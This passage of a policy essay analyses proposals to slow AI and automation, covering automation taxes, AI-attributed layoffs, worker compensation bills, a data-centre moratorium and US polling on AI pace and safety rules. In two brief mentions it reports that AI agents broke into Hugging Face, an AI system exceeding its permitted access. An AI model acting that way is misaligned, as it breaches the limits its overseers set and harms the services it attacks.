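Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, do arrive at a tax of that size. They observe that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but all the firms in the market share the loss of that worker's spending. In the main case of their model, the share of tasks that each firm automates and the share that would maximise the firms' joint profits are:

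**each firm's choice = (s − ℓ/N) / k**

**best choice for all firms together = (s − ℓ) / k**

Here s is what a firm saves by automating a task, ℓ is the spending the market loses for each displaced worker, N is the number of competing firms, and k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the market, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost income. With a wage of 100, s is 70 and ℓ is 35. With ten firms and a k of 100, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although all of them would profit most at 35%. No firm gains by holding back alone, so a voluntary agreement would collapse, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Dunham's expert described. The tax that corrects this is 31.5 per task, equal to the lost sales that fall on rivals, and would raise the cost of using AI from 30 to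 61.5.

This argument is just as strong when AI is cheap, unlike in the example of the hundred jobs. If AI cost nothing, the firms would automate 96.5% of tasks although 65% would be best for them jointly, and that gap is the same as when they have to pay for AI. When AI also increases output, the gap widens, because every firm automates to take customers from rivals doing the same.

The model gives a reason to suspect that competition speeds up automation, but it is weak support for a tax as high as 100%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas choose the parameters for illustration and do not estimate the lost demand from data. They also assume in the basic model that owners spend none of their profits in the market, but they later relax this and report that the gap persists. More importantly, when spending falls in the basic model, prices fall but the quantity of goods does not. Buyers therefore recover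 part of what firms lose, and a measure based on the firms' profits leaves that out.

### What a cheque does not replace

Some reasons for slowing replacement would still apply even if every displaced worker received full pay for life. A job gives people a daily routine, colleagues and the knowledge that others need what they do. Someone who loses it to a machine may feel worthless even if their income stays the same. This is a good reason to let people finish careers they have built over decades, but a weaker reason to preserve a job for ever, because there may be little dignity in doing work that everyone knows a machine could do better.

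Replacement also affects people who keep their jobs. Workers can ask for more money or refuse a bad shift because the employer would struggle without them. Once software can do the work, the employer can credibly threaten to use it, and workers lose that leverage before anyone is dismissed. *Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, an MIT news article, describes research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who also co-wrote *Optimal Gradualism*. They find that firms often automate to avoid paying some workers more than similar people earn elsewhere. A company may even install call-centre technology that makes it less efficient if it saves enough on wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about a fifth of the growth in US income inequality to this motive.

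Automation of this kind moves money from workers to owners without making the country richer, so slowing it costs society little. But a temporary tax would protect workers' bargaining power only until the tax expired. People who care mainly about bargaining power may therefore prefer lasting rules, such as union contracts that give staff a say in what their employer automates.

Entry-level jobs raise a different problem, because they also train people to become experienced workers. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year for work worth $50,000, and accepts the $10,000 loss because some trainees become good senior lawyers. If AI can do the trainee's work for $5,000, that work is worth only $5,000 to the firm, and training the same person now costs it $55,000 a year. The firm may hire experienced lawyers from its rivals instead. This is a sensible decision for each firm, but if every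 firm makes it, the profession will run short of experienced lawyers.

A general automation tax is a poor tool for this problem because it applies equally to replacing trainees and replacing other workers. A training subsidy or a rule about the number of trainees would be more precise. The value of either depends on what AI can do in ten years. If it can do the senior lawyer's work by then, the firm will have trained people for jobs that no longer exist. AI may also teach beginners faster than years of routine drafting did, so fewer trainee posts could produce the same number of experts.

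### How many jobs has AI taken so far?

By late 2026, employers blame AI for many more job cuts than they did a year earlier, but the overall labour market has held up. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total for November at 75,321, which is 71% more than in October and the highest for that month since 2022. Employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts, or 28%, to AI, according to a Chinese news summary, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which is 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

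That is fewer than one in every thousand American workers. Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same eleven months, and unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, thinks the important change is in which companies cite AI. In November, consumer-product makers and insurers cited it as well as technology companies, and they tied it to long-term plans for organising work.

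Challenger's count measures what employers say about their plans. A chief executive may credit AI for a cut caused by weak sales or too much hiring, because that makes the company look modern. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) contrasted such explanations with labour data that did not support them. Some cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to shrink its supply-chain workforce by 20–30% by 2030. The monthly figures also vary widely, and November's AI count was more than 16 times October's, which suggests a few large announcements more than a sudden change in technology. But the count can also be too low, because a company that stops hiring juniors or leaves posts empty has no layoffs to announce.

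The Stanford preprint that Tawil cites can detect missing hires because it uses payroll records that show how many people of each age work in each occupation. However, the 16% decline it found for young people in exposed occupations is relative to less exposed workers. If employment fell from 100 to 94 in the exposed group and rose from 100 to 112 in the comparison group, the relative decline would be 16%, although only 6% of the exposed jobs had gone. The preprint compares workers within the same firm, which rules out the explanation that exposed workers had struggling employers. Other causes that hit the same occupations, such as the end of the hiring boom in software after the pandemic, are harder to rule out.

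In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compared how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole economy had changed since the release of ChatGPT with how quickly it changed in the early years of office computers and the internet. It found no discernible disruption. This method would detect a large movement of workers out of clerical jobs, for example, but not a loss concentrated in a small group. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of the workforce, a 16% fall in their employment would affect about 0.3% of all workers. The Stanford and Yale results are therefore compatible. Both predate the models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about how current AI affects jobs.

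The data suggest that AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career but has not yet displaced workers on a large scale. Employers seem to be automating jobs more slowly than the labour market can absorb the workers affected, with entry-level work the most likely exception. If that continued, slowing replacement would bring little benefit.

A government that waited for mass layoffs might act too late. In Lehr and Restrepo's simulations in which workers can save, the best policy holds the new technology back almost completely for about five years, so that people can build up savings and change occupation before their wages fall. The largest income losses come more than a decade after that. A government following this policy would have to act on a forecast. If the job losses never came, it would have given up years of cost savings from the technology to protect workers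 who were not in danger.

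## The cases for restraining both and for restraining neither

Economists who favour slower automation see no reason to slow AI progress, and Amodei's plan for slower progress leaves employers free to automate. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to restrain both. Others would restrain neither, and many of them would compensate the workers who lose out.

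### One race, two dangers

Sanders starts from what AI companies are trying to build. In a Senate speech published on govinfo, the US government's document service, he quoted OpenAI's charter, which sets the goal of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems could take over most jobs, and they would be hard to control because they would be better than people at tasks such as programming and research. On this view, a company cannot reach the goal without creating both dangers, and competition pushes every company towards it.

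In the Guardian article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders also objects that a handful of billionaires are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI without democratic input, even though their choices affect both who has work and whether people stay in control.

Unions and the researchers who fear a catastrophe also have political reasons to ally. Brookings reports that just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union and that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised. Unions therefore need allies to protect office workers, while the researchers need voters. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and AI safety groups such as Encode AI signed a joint letter to Congress, which appears on the website of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions. Another signatory, the Future of Life Institute, brought unions,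 faith groups and conservative media figures together behind a declaration against what its president calls a "reckless race-to-replace humans". In September 2026 it organised an assembly in Washington with both Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, on the programme, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

The most complete attempt to restrain both in one law is a moratorium on data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced in March 2026. Under the Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, include policies to prevent job displacement, give the public a share of the wealth that AI companies create, and protect electricity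 customers, the environment and local communities. In the meantime, the United States would stop exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Sanders' announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), presents the moratorium as a way to stop a single global race that could eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or destroy the planet.

This design gives the allies leverage because AI companies could not expand until Congress had dealt with both safety and jobs. Even a company that cared about neither would have a reason to lobby Congress to act on both.

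### Would the allies accept the same law?

The moratorium would slow both capability and adoption but stop neither, because existing data centres would keep running.

The allies also agree more about starting the halt than about what should end it. "Policies to prevent job displacement" could mean an automation ban or a modest worker training programme, and Congress would decide which was enough. If it offered strict testing of new models and a small fund for worker training, safety groups would have most of what they want and little reason to hold out for the unions. If it offered strong job protection and voluntary testing instead, unions might accept a deal that left OpenAI and Google free to train whatever models they liked.

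Sanders and Casar have themselves written separate bills for the two dangers. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists the provisions of their proposed ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence), and none covers workplace automation. Casar's bill on AI and jobs does not limit what models can do. The claim that the same companies cause both dangers is also only partly true, since any employer can decide to replace its staff.

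*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) traces the split to different beliefs about the technology. It says that critics who want to slow capability often share AI executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, while people who want to limit adoption tend to treat existing professions and organisations as fixed and expect technology to fit around them.

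Many people on the left do not believe that AI poses a catastrophic danger. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) describes critics who dismiss talk of such danger as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of a technology and so benefits the companies selling it. The article itself treats the danger as serious and calls for unions and regulators to confront it together. Building workers have a more practical reason to stay out of such an alliance, because data centres provide a lot of construction work and a moratorium would end much of it.

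Some of the evidence for the joint campaign is also poor. Sanders cites his Senate committee staff's estimate that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. According to The Daily Beast's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs*, that number came from an analysis based on ChatGPT. The campaign's case that job loss is urgent depends partly on this estimate, though its argument that one race produces both dangers does not.

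### Paying the losers

Compensation appeals to people who expect AI to make the country much richer. If it does, the winners can pay the losers and still come out ahead. Slowing the technology would shrink the gain that funds those payments. For routine work, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that everybody else gained far more than the affected workers lost.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the most conventional version, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, on 23 October 2026. American unemployment benefits normally last up to 26 weeks. Under the bill, they could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The bill would also set federal minimum standards and create an allowance for jobseekers outside the unemployment benefits system, such as gig workers. Its Transition Wages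 programme would support people while they retrain after losing their jobs to technological change. Blake mentions 26 additional weeks of this support, but also cites a report of income support for up to two years.

None of these benefits slows AI. The taxes Wyden proposed separately might slow it slightly, because an excise tax on data-centre operators and the loss of some of their tax breaks would raise the cost of training and running models.

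Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, from August 2026, would mainly compensate workers but would also slow automation a little. Large AI companies would pay a tax based on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. A firm that ran an open-weight model to cut workforce costs would pay the tax itself. The money would create jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure and child care, and the tax rate would rise with unemployment. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) adds that the tax would save existing jobs by helping to offset the tax break companies get for automating.

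The number of jobs a tax on AI would save depends on how much cheaper AI is than workers. American employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, so a clerk who earns $60,000 costs at least $64,590. Software that does the same work for $62,000 is cheaper for the firm, although it costs more than the clerk's wage. A 5% tax, if the seller passed it on in full, would raise the price of the software to $65,100 and save the job. If the software cost $20,000, the tax would have to exceed 220%. A recession would also raise the rate of Casar's tax, even if AI did not cause the recession.

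OpenAI proposed a broader package in its April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper calls for automatically triggered safety nets, dividends for citizens from AI-driven growth, and plans for containing rogue AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). It also suggests a robot tax and a four-day week. AI companies would provide part of the starting capital for a public wealth fund that invests in AI developers and other businesses, according to corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants the electricity grid to grow faster, which would help it build data centres. The package would therefore slow automation slightly through the robot tax and speed up AI through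 grid expansion.

A wealth fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. To pay $1,000 a year to each of about 260 million American adults, a fund that distributes 4% of its value annually would need $6.5 trillion. Some people on both sides of the argument about restraint support the idea. Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed his own fund in June, with money from a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

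OpenAI has not committed to carrying out its ideas. Sam Altman called OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) a starting point, and it had drawn more than 400 responses by June. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants for 14 independent projects to test and develop such ideas. The grants don't oblige the company to put money into a public fund.

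### Too late, too little, or never

The full 52 weeks of benefits in Wyden's bill might come too late for many people. By the time unemployment rose from October's 4.1% to 8.5%, roughly 7.5 million more people would be out of work, in a labour force of about 170 million. Automatic triggers act faster than a new law, but only when the number they track changes, and job losses among young office workers would barely change the national unemployment rate. Transition Wages could reach small groups because they would depend on why a person lost their job. But officials would have to decide which layoffs technology had caused, and employers' explanations are unreliable.

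Benefits might also run out long before the loss ends. If a 45-year-old's salary falls from $90,000 to $60,000 for the remaining 20 years of a career, the total loss is $600,000. A year of benefits at half the old salary pays $45,000. Retraining would have to make up most of the difference, and Brookings judges that neither the permanent nor the emergency part of the American system works adequately or serves everyone it should.

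Income support does not replace the purpose, dignity and company that people get from work. According to *‘Slow this thing down’*, Sanders asked students at Stanford, "What do we do with our lives?" Casar's public jobs address this better than a cheque would, though a laid-off accountant may not see a child care job as continuing the same career. OpenAI's four-day week could keep people in the jobs they already have. If AI takes over a fifth of the work of 100 employees, all 100 can stay and work four days instead of five. But with weekly pay unchanged, each hour of work costs the employer 25% more, so a firm that wants to cut costs would rather dismiss 20 people.

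Workers also have reasons to doubt that compensation will come. In remarks reported by The American Bazaar, Sanders asked, "And who's going to determine the check that you get, really?" The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) reports that since 1973 productivity has risen 150% and corporate profits more than 370%, while the average worker's real wage has fallen by nearly $30 a week. With other measures of inflation, or when benefits such as health insurance are counted, workers' pay has risen, though usually much less than productivity.

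Workers have the most bargaining power before employers automate. Afterward, a later Congress can cut the promised benefits at little political risk if few people depend on them. Promises are easier to believe when payments start before the job losses, or when people own shares that a government would find hard to take back. Brookings points to Social Security and Medicare as bargains that outlasted changes of government. Wyden's bill has yet to pass and is unlikely to in a Republican-controlled Congress, while employers are already automating.

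### Institutions as brakes

Kapoor and colleagues argue that society already slows AI down. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

When they find a bottleneck, they ask whether institutions could safely ease it, for example by making drug testing more efficient. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to defending the status quo for its own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want much more effort to go into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Highly capable models will probably remain widely available, so a defence that relies on every model behaving well is not enough.

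This argument is stronger for jobs than for loss of control. A hospital may need years to reorganise around AI, which gives its staff time to adjust, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need institutions like hospitals to adopt them first. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. Those results give reason to doubt that fully automated research has arrived, but they do not show how long the gap will last.

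Some institutions are also adopting AI quickly. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Their warning is a reason to work more on resilience, but also a reason to doubt that institutions will set a safe pace by themselves. Loosening bottlenecks can also eliminate jobs. For example, Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on legal advice from AI. Lifting those bans would help clients but take work from some lawyers.

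### Full speed ahead

President Trump wants AI to accelerate, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026). In September he told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence", as Cappelletti reports. A central argument against sweeping limits is competition with China.

Some people in the industry also predict such abundance that losing a job would no longer matter. Elon Musk has said, "AI and robots will replace all jobs. Working will be optional," though he has also said he would slow AI down if he could. Others see regulation as the threat. Sanders writes that the investor Peter Thiel calls people who want to regulate AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

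A more careful argument for speed is that each year of delay postpones cures and cheaper services, while the catastrophe and mass unemployment that would justify the delay remain forecasts. Jacobin lists failed predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, but draws the opposite lesson, that false alarms make people less likely to respond when the danger is real.

These arguments do not all support both faster AI progress and faster job replacement. Competition with China is a reason to keep improving frontier models, but replacing call-centre staff sooner would do little for national security beyond bringing AI companies more revenue. Musk's prediction that work will become optional is good news only if somebody pays the people who stop working, on a scale far beyond Wyden's bill.

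## Does the public want frontier AI slowed?

Few Americans share President Trump's wish to accelerate AI. In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast in the United States and only 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel and had a margin of error of ±2.9 percentage points.

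Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may mean any of four things. They may feel that the world is changing too quickly, without having a policy in mind. They may want companies to test models before release, even if that takes time. They may want companies to pause work on more powerful models or improve them more slowly. Or they may want fewer AI products in their daily lives. Only people who want a pause or slower improvement are asking for technical pacing.

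### A feeling about pace

Other pollsters have found majorities of a similar size. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A May YouGov survey for the Economist put the share at 71%, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) describes a Fox News poll from the start of the year in which six in ten voters said the *use* of AI was moving too quickly.

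| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | "Too fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, early 2026 | Registered voters | Use of AI in the US | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | Adults, probability-based panel | How fast AI is advancing | 63% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | Adults, opt-in panel | Pace of AI development | 71% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, probability-based panel | Development of AI technology in the US | 64% |

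The Pew and AP-NORC results are almost identical, but this does not show that opinion stayed the same between the polls, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Amodei called for a slowdown. Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", and 75% of those who gave an opinion said "too quickly". Repeated questions from one pollster are a better guide to trends, and the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that worry had grown by September.

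Fox News asked about the use of AI and AP-NORC asked about its development, but the results differ by only four points. Many people may think both are moving too fast, or may not distinguish between what laboratories build and what employers and schools adopt. Either way, a "too fast" majority does not show support for slowing AI development in particular.

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). About half gave promoting innovation that rating. People rated each goal separately, so the results do not show which they would put first.

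The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed had different worries. A truck driver in Minnesota imagined self-driving lorries running day and night on his local motorway. A teacher in Utah, who uses AI to write assignments, feared for children and privacy. A retirement-age Republican in New Mexico thought people would overuse AI and become lazy, but the speed of progress didn't bother her. A cap on training compute would do little about any of these worries in the near term.

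### Testing, even if it takes longer

Safety rules are more popular than a halt. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. These supporters accept a slowdown for the sake of safety, but most would presumably be just as satisfied if companies could meet the standards without losing any time.

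Many Americans also think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Between 16 June and 19 July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% answered too little and 8% too much.

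Some poll questions make caution hard to reject. In May 2025, 77% of Americans said they would rather AI companies take their time and avoid errors, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). The alternative was fast development with mistakes along the way, so anyone who disliked mistakes had to choose slowness. In May 2026, Fox News pollsters posed a similar choice to 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, asking whether regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% chose the public interest and 19% chose innovation.

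Between 30 July and 7 August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults from opt-in panels a briefing and the best arguments for and against each proposal, all checked by experts on both sides. One proposal would require AI programs that make decisions in areas such as health care, banking and hiring to pass a government test before use. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 59–69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the warning that so much caution would hurt innovation. But 77–84% found the arguments in favour convincing, and 79% ended up supporting the test.

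At least a third of the respondents must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing, and most people still chose the test. Support for testing is therefore less likely to come only from people who have never heard the case against it. However, everyone in the survey read the arguments, so there is no comparison group to show how much reading them changed people's minds. The proposal also covers ordinary decision-making software, so a bank's crude credit-scoring program could fail the test, while a laboratory could train a far more capable model for its own research without taking any test.

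### A pause depends on the alternative

Support for stopping AI development is high when people have no attractive alternative, but falls sharply when they have one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents could support both policies, although companies cannot follow both at once.

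Quinnipiac University asked people to choose among four options for what AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety by 30%; the other 23% chose one of the remaining two options or gave no answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published six days after Amodei's September essay, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These two polls are the best evidence of public support for technical pacing, because they offered slower progress as a choice separate from a halt. They don't show how much slower people want progress to be.

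The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation of advanced AI, tested a ban against two different alternatives. On 10 and 11 June 2026, it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of each option:

- **Ban:** building systems more powerful than existing ones would be illegal "for the time being", until further research had proved that they would be safe.
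- **Regulatory guardrails:** developers of advanced AI would have to adopt safety measures and security standards, including protection against bioweapons and against AI evading human control.
- **No regulation:** the law would hold users responsible for illegal activity and place no additional rules on the companies that make the models.

Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Because 63% and 66% add up to 129%, at least 29% of respondents must have ranked guardrails above the ban and the ban above no regulation.

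| Proposed halt | Alternative offered | Support for the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate pause until proven safe (Future of Life Institute) | None | Just under two-thirds |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems (AI Policy Institute) | No regulation | 63% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac University) | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems (AI Policy Institute) | Mandatory guardrails | 21% |

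When the same AIPI survey offered no alternative policy, 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. That is close to the temporary ban that only 21% preferred to guardrails. The policies are not identical, because a model can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people. But at least 48% of respondents agreed with the statement and also chose guardrails over the ban. Many of them may believe that guardrails are enough to ensure control, which researchers such as Lifland dispute.

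### AIPI's interest in the result

The AI Policy Institute's preferred policy did best in its own survey. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters want safe deployment rather than a ban or a free-for-all. According to the report, most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. The three questions on a ban, guardrails and no regulation did not. They did not mention that guardrails might slow innovation or that a ban might let China catch up, and the no-regulation option opened with the unappealing idea that AI systems would face no requirements at all.

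Support for safety rules was lower when AIPI included objections in its questions, but most respondents still supported them. When a question included critics' warnings about government influence and slower American development, 59% supported government testing for national security risks and 23% opposed it. When another question gave opponents' arguments against a bill that would require safety tests before release, 71% supported the bill and 13% opposed it.

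AIPI published its full questions, so these weaknesses are easy to find. Its opt-in sample might also overrepresent people with strong views about AI, but a modest bias could not reverse gaps of more than 40 points. The finding that a ban is much less popular than guardrails also agrees with results from Quinnipiac and CBS, which have no stake in AI regulation. This order of preference is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

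### Data centres near home

Halting data-centre construction would limit the compute for future models, but people have other reasons to oppose data centres. The Annenberg survey asked whether people supported or opposed "the construction of new data centers in your area". Opposition rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Of the 1,320 people in the summer survey, 1,241 had also answered the earlier one, and their answers shifted by about as much, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain the change.

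Over the same months, the share of respondents who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within sampling error. The new opposition therefore seems to come from concerns specific to data centres rather than from growing hostility to AI. In the summer, heavy AI users were almost as likely to oppose local data centres as people who had not used AI in the previous month (60% compared with 64%).

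A March 2026 Quinnipiac poll found that 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Annenberg found 49% opposed that season, partly because its poll included a "neither support nor oppose" option, which 30% chose. Of those who took a side, about 70% were opposed.

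AIPI again found that answers depended on the alternative offered. When the choice was between local data centres with no AI-specific rules and no new data centres, 57% chose a local ban and 21% chose to allow construction. When the data centres came with AI guardrails, support for a ban fell to 38%, and 47% would allow construction. The nine-point lead for construction is only slightly larger than the sampling error for such a gap, so it is much less certain than the 19-point fall in support for a ban.

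The guardrails in this question combined safety requirements, transparency rules and help for workers, such as retraining. None of them would lower electricity bills or save water. Some voters may object to data centres partly because they distrust the companies that use them. If so, they would accept the bargain behind Sanders' moratorium, which is to allow construction in return for laws on AI. Others may have chosen the guardrails option only because it sounded like a compromise. A question that offered cheaper electricity instead of AI rules would help to distinguish the two groups.

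These results are weak evidence of support for a national moratorium. A person who wants no data centre nearby may be happy for a company to build it in another state, where the company could train the same models.

### Fewer AI products in daily life

The harms people expect from AI often come from products already on sale. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how AI is likely to affect different areas of life over the next ten years. In the summer, 69% expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. Medical research was the exception among 13 areas, with 57% in the spring expecting AI to help it and 16% expecting harm.

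A pause in training could delay the medical advances that people want without changing the chatbots and data collection that they dislike. Someone with these views might prefer strict limits on AI for children and faster progress on medical models. Wanting less AI in some places could therefore be compatible with more capable frontier models.

People are comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, and less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes or driving their taxis, according to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*. These answers show whom people trust with a task, but not whether they think the law should forbid AI from doing it. Polls on bans in particular occupations measure that more directly.

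Even fear of catastrophe does not always lead people to want slower AI development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who worries mainly about misuse might want stronger policing or limits on access, while the case for more time to align models depends more on the danger from autonomous agents.

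### Would people give up the lead over China?

Several pollsters have asked about limits on AI in questions that include the most common objection, that the United States could fall behind China. Change Research, an online polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured careful AI development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

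Voters do care about competition with China. In a March 2025 Change Research survey, a majority also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's AI development. AIPI found that 64% favoured restricting exports of AI software and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, while 16% were opposed. This combination of rules at home and restrictions on rivals is close to Anthropic's position.

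But the questions make the sacrifice easy to accept. Respondents may take "stricter rules" to mean a few months of testing, and losing the lead to mean that the best chatbot will be Chinese, whereas Amodei fears military domination. Support could fall if opponents of a slowdown campaigned mainly on that fear. People also don't have to vote the way they answered a survey question about a hypothetical trade-off.

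Americans are less united on working with other countries, although a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement. In May 2026, Fox News found that 51% favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49% favoured acting independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it. AIPI found 55% in favour and 26% against when it asked about shared safety standards and compared them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. It also let respondents say they were not sure, and 19% did.

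A treaty with a narrow purpose may win public support more easily. In the Maryland survey, 74% favoured an international ban on weapons that use AI to fire without human control, with an agency to enforce it. Support was down from 81% in 2024 but still included about three-quarters of each party. All these polls sampled Americans, so they don't show whether an international slowdown would be popular in the other countries that would have to join it. People in Europe, India or China may weigh the risks and benefits differently.

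### Party and age

Democrats are more worried than Republicans about the speed of AI, but both parties support safety rules. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. But 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred AIPI's guardrails to no regulation, and in the Maryland survey slightly more Republicans than Democrats supported government tests.

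One likely reason is that people who are asked whether the government has done enough are partly judging Trump, whereas Republicans can support a proposed safety test without criticising their president. If this is the reason, their support might shrink once he campaigned against a particular bill. Even so, Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, finds it striking that AI is relatively unpolarised in such a divided country, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in the spring.

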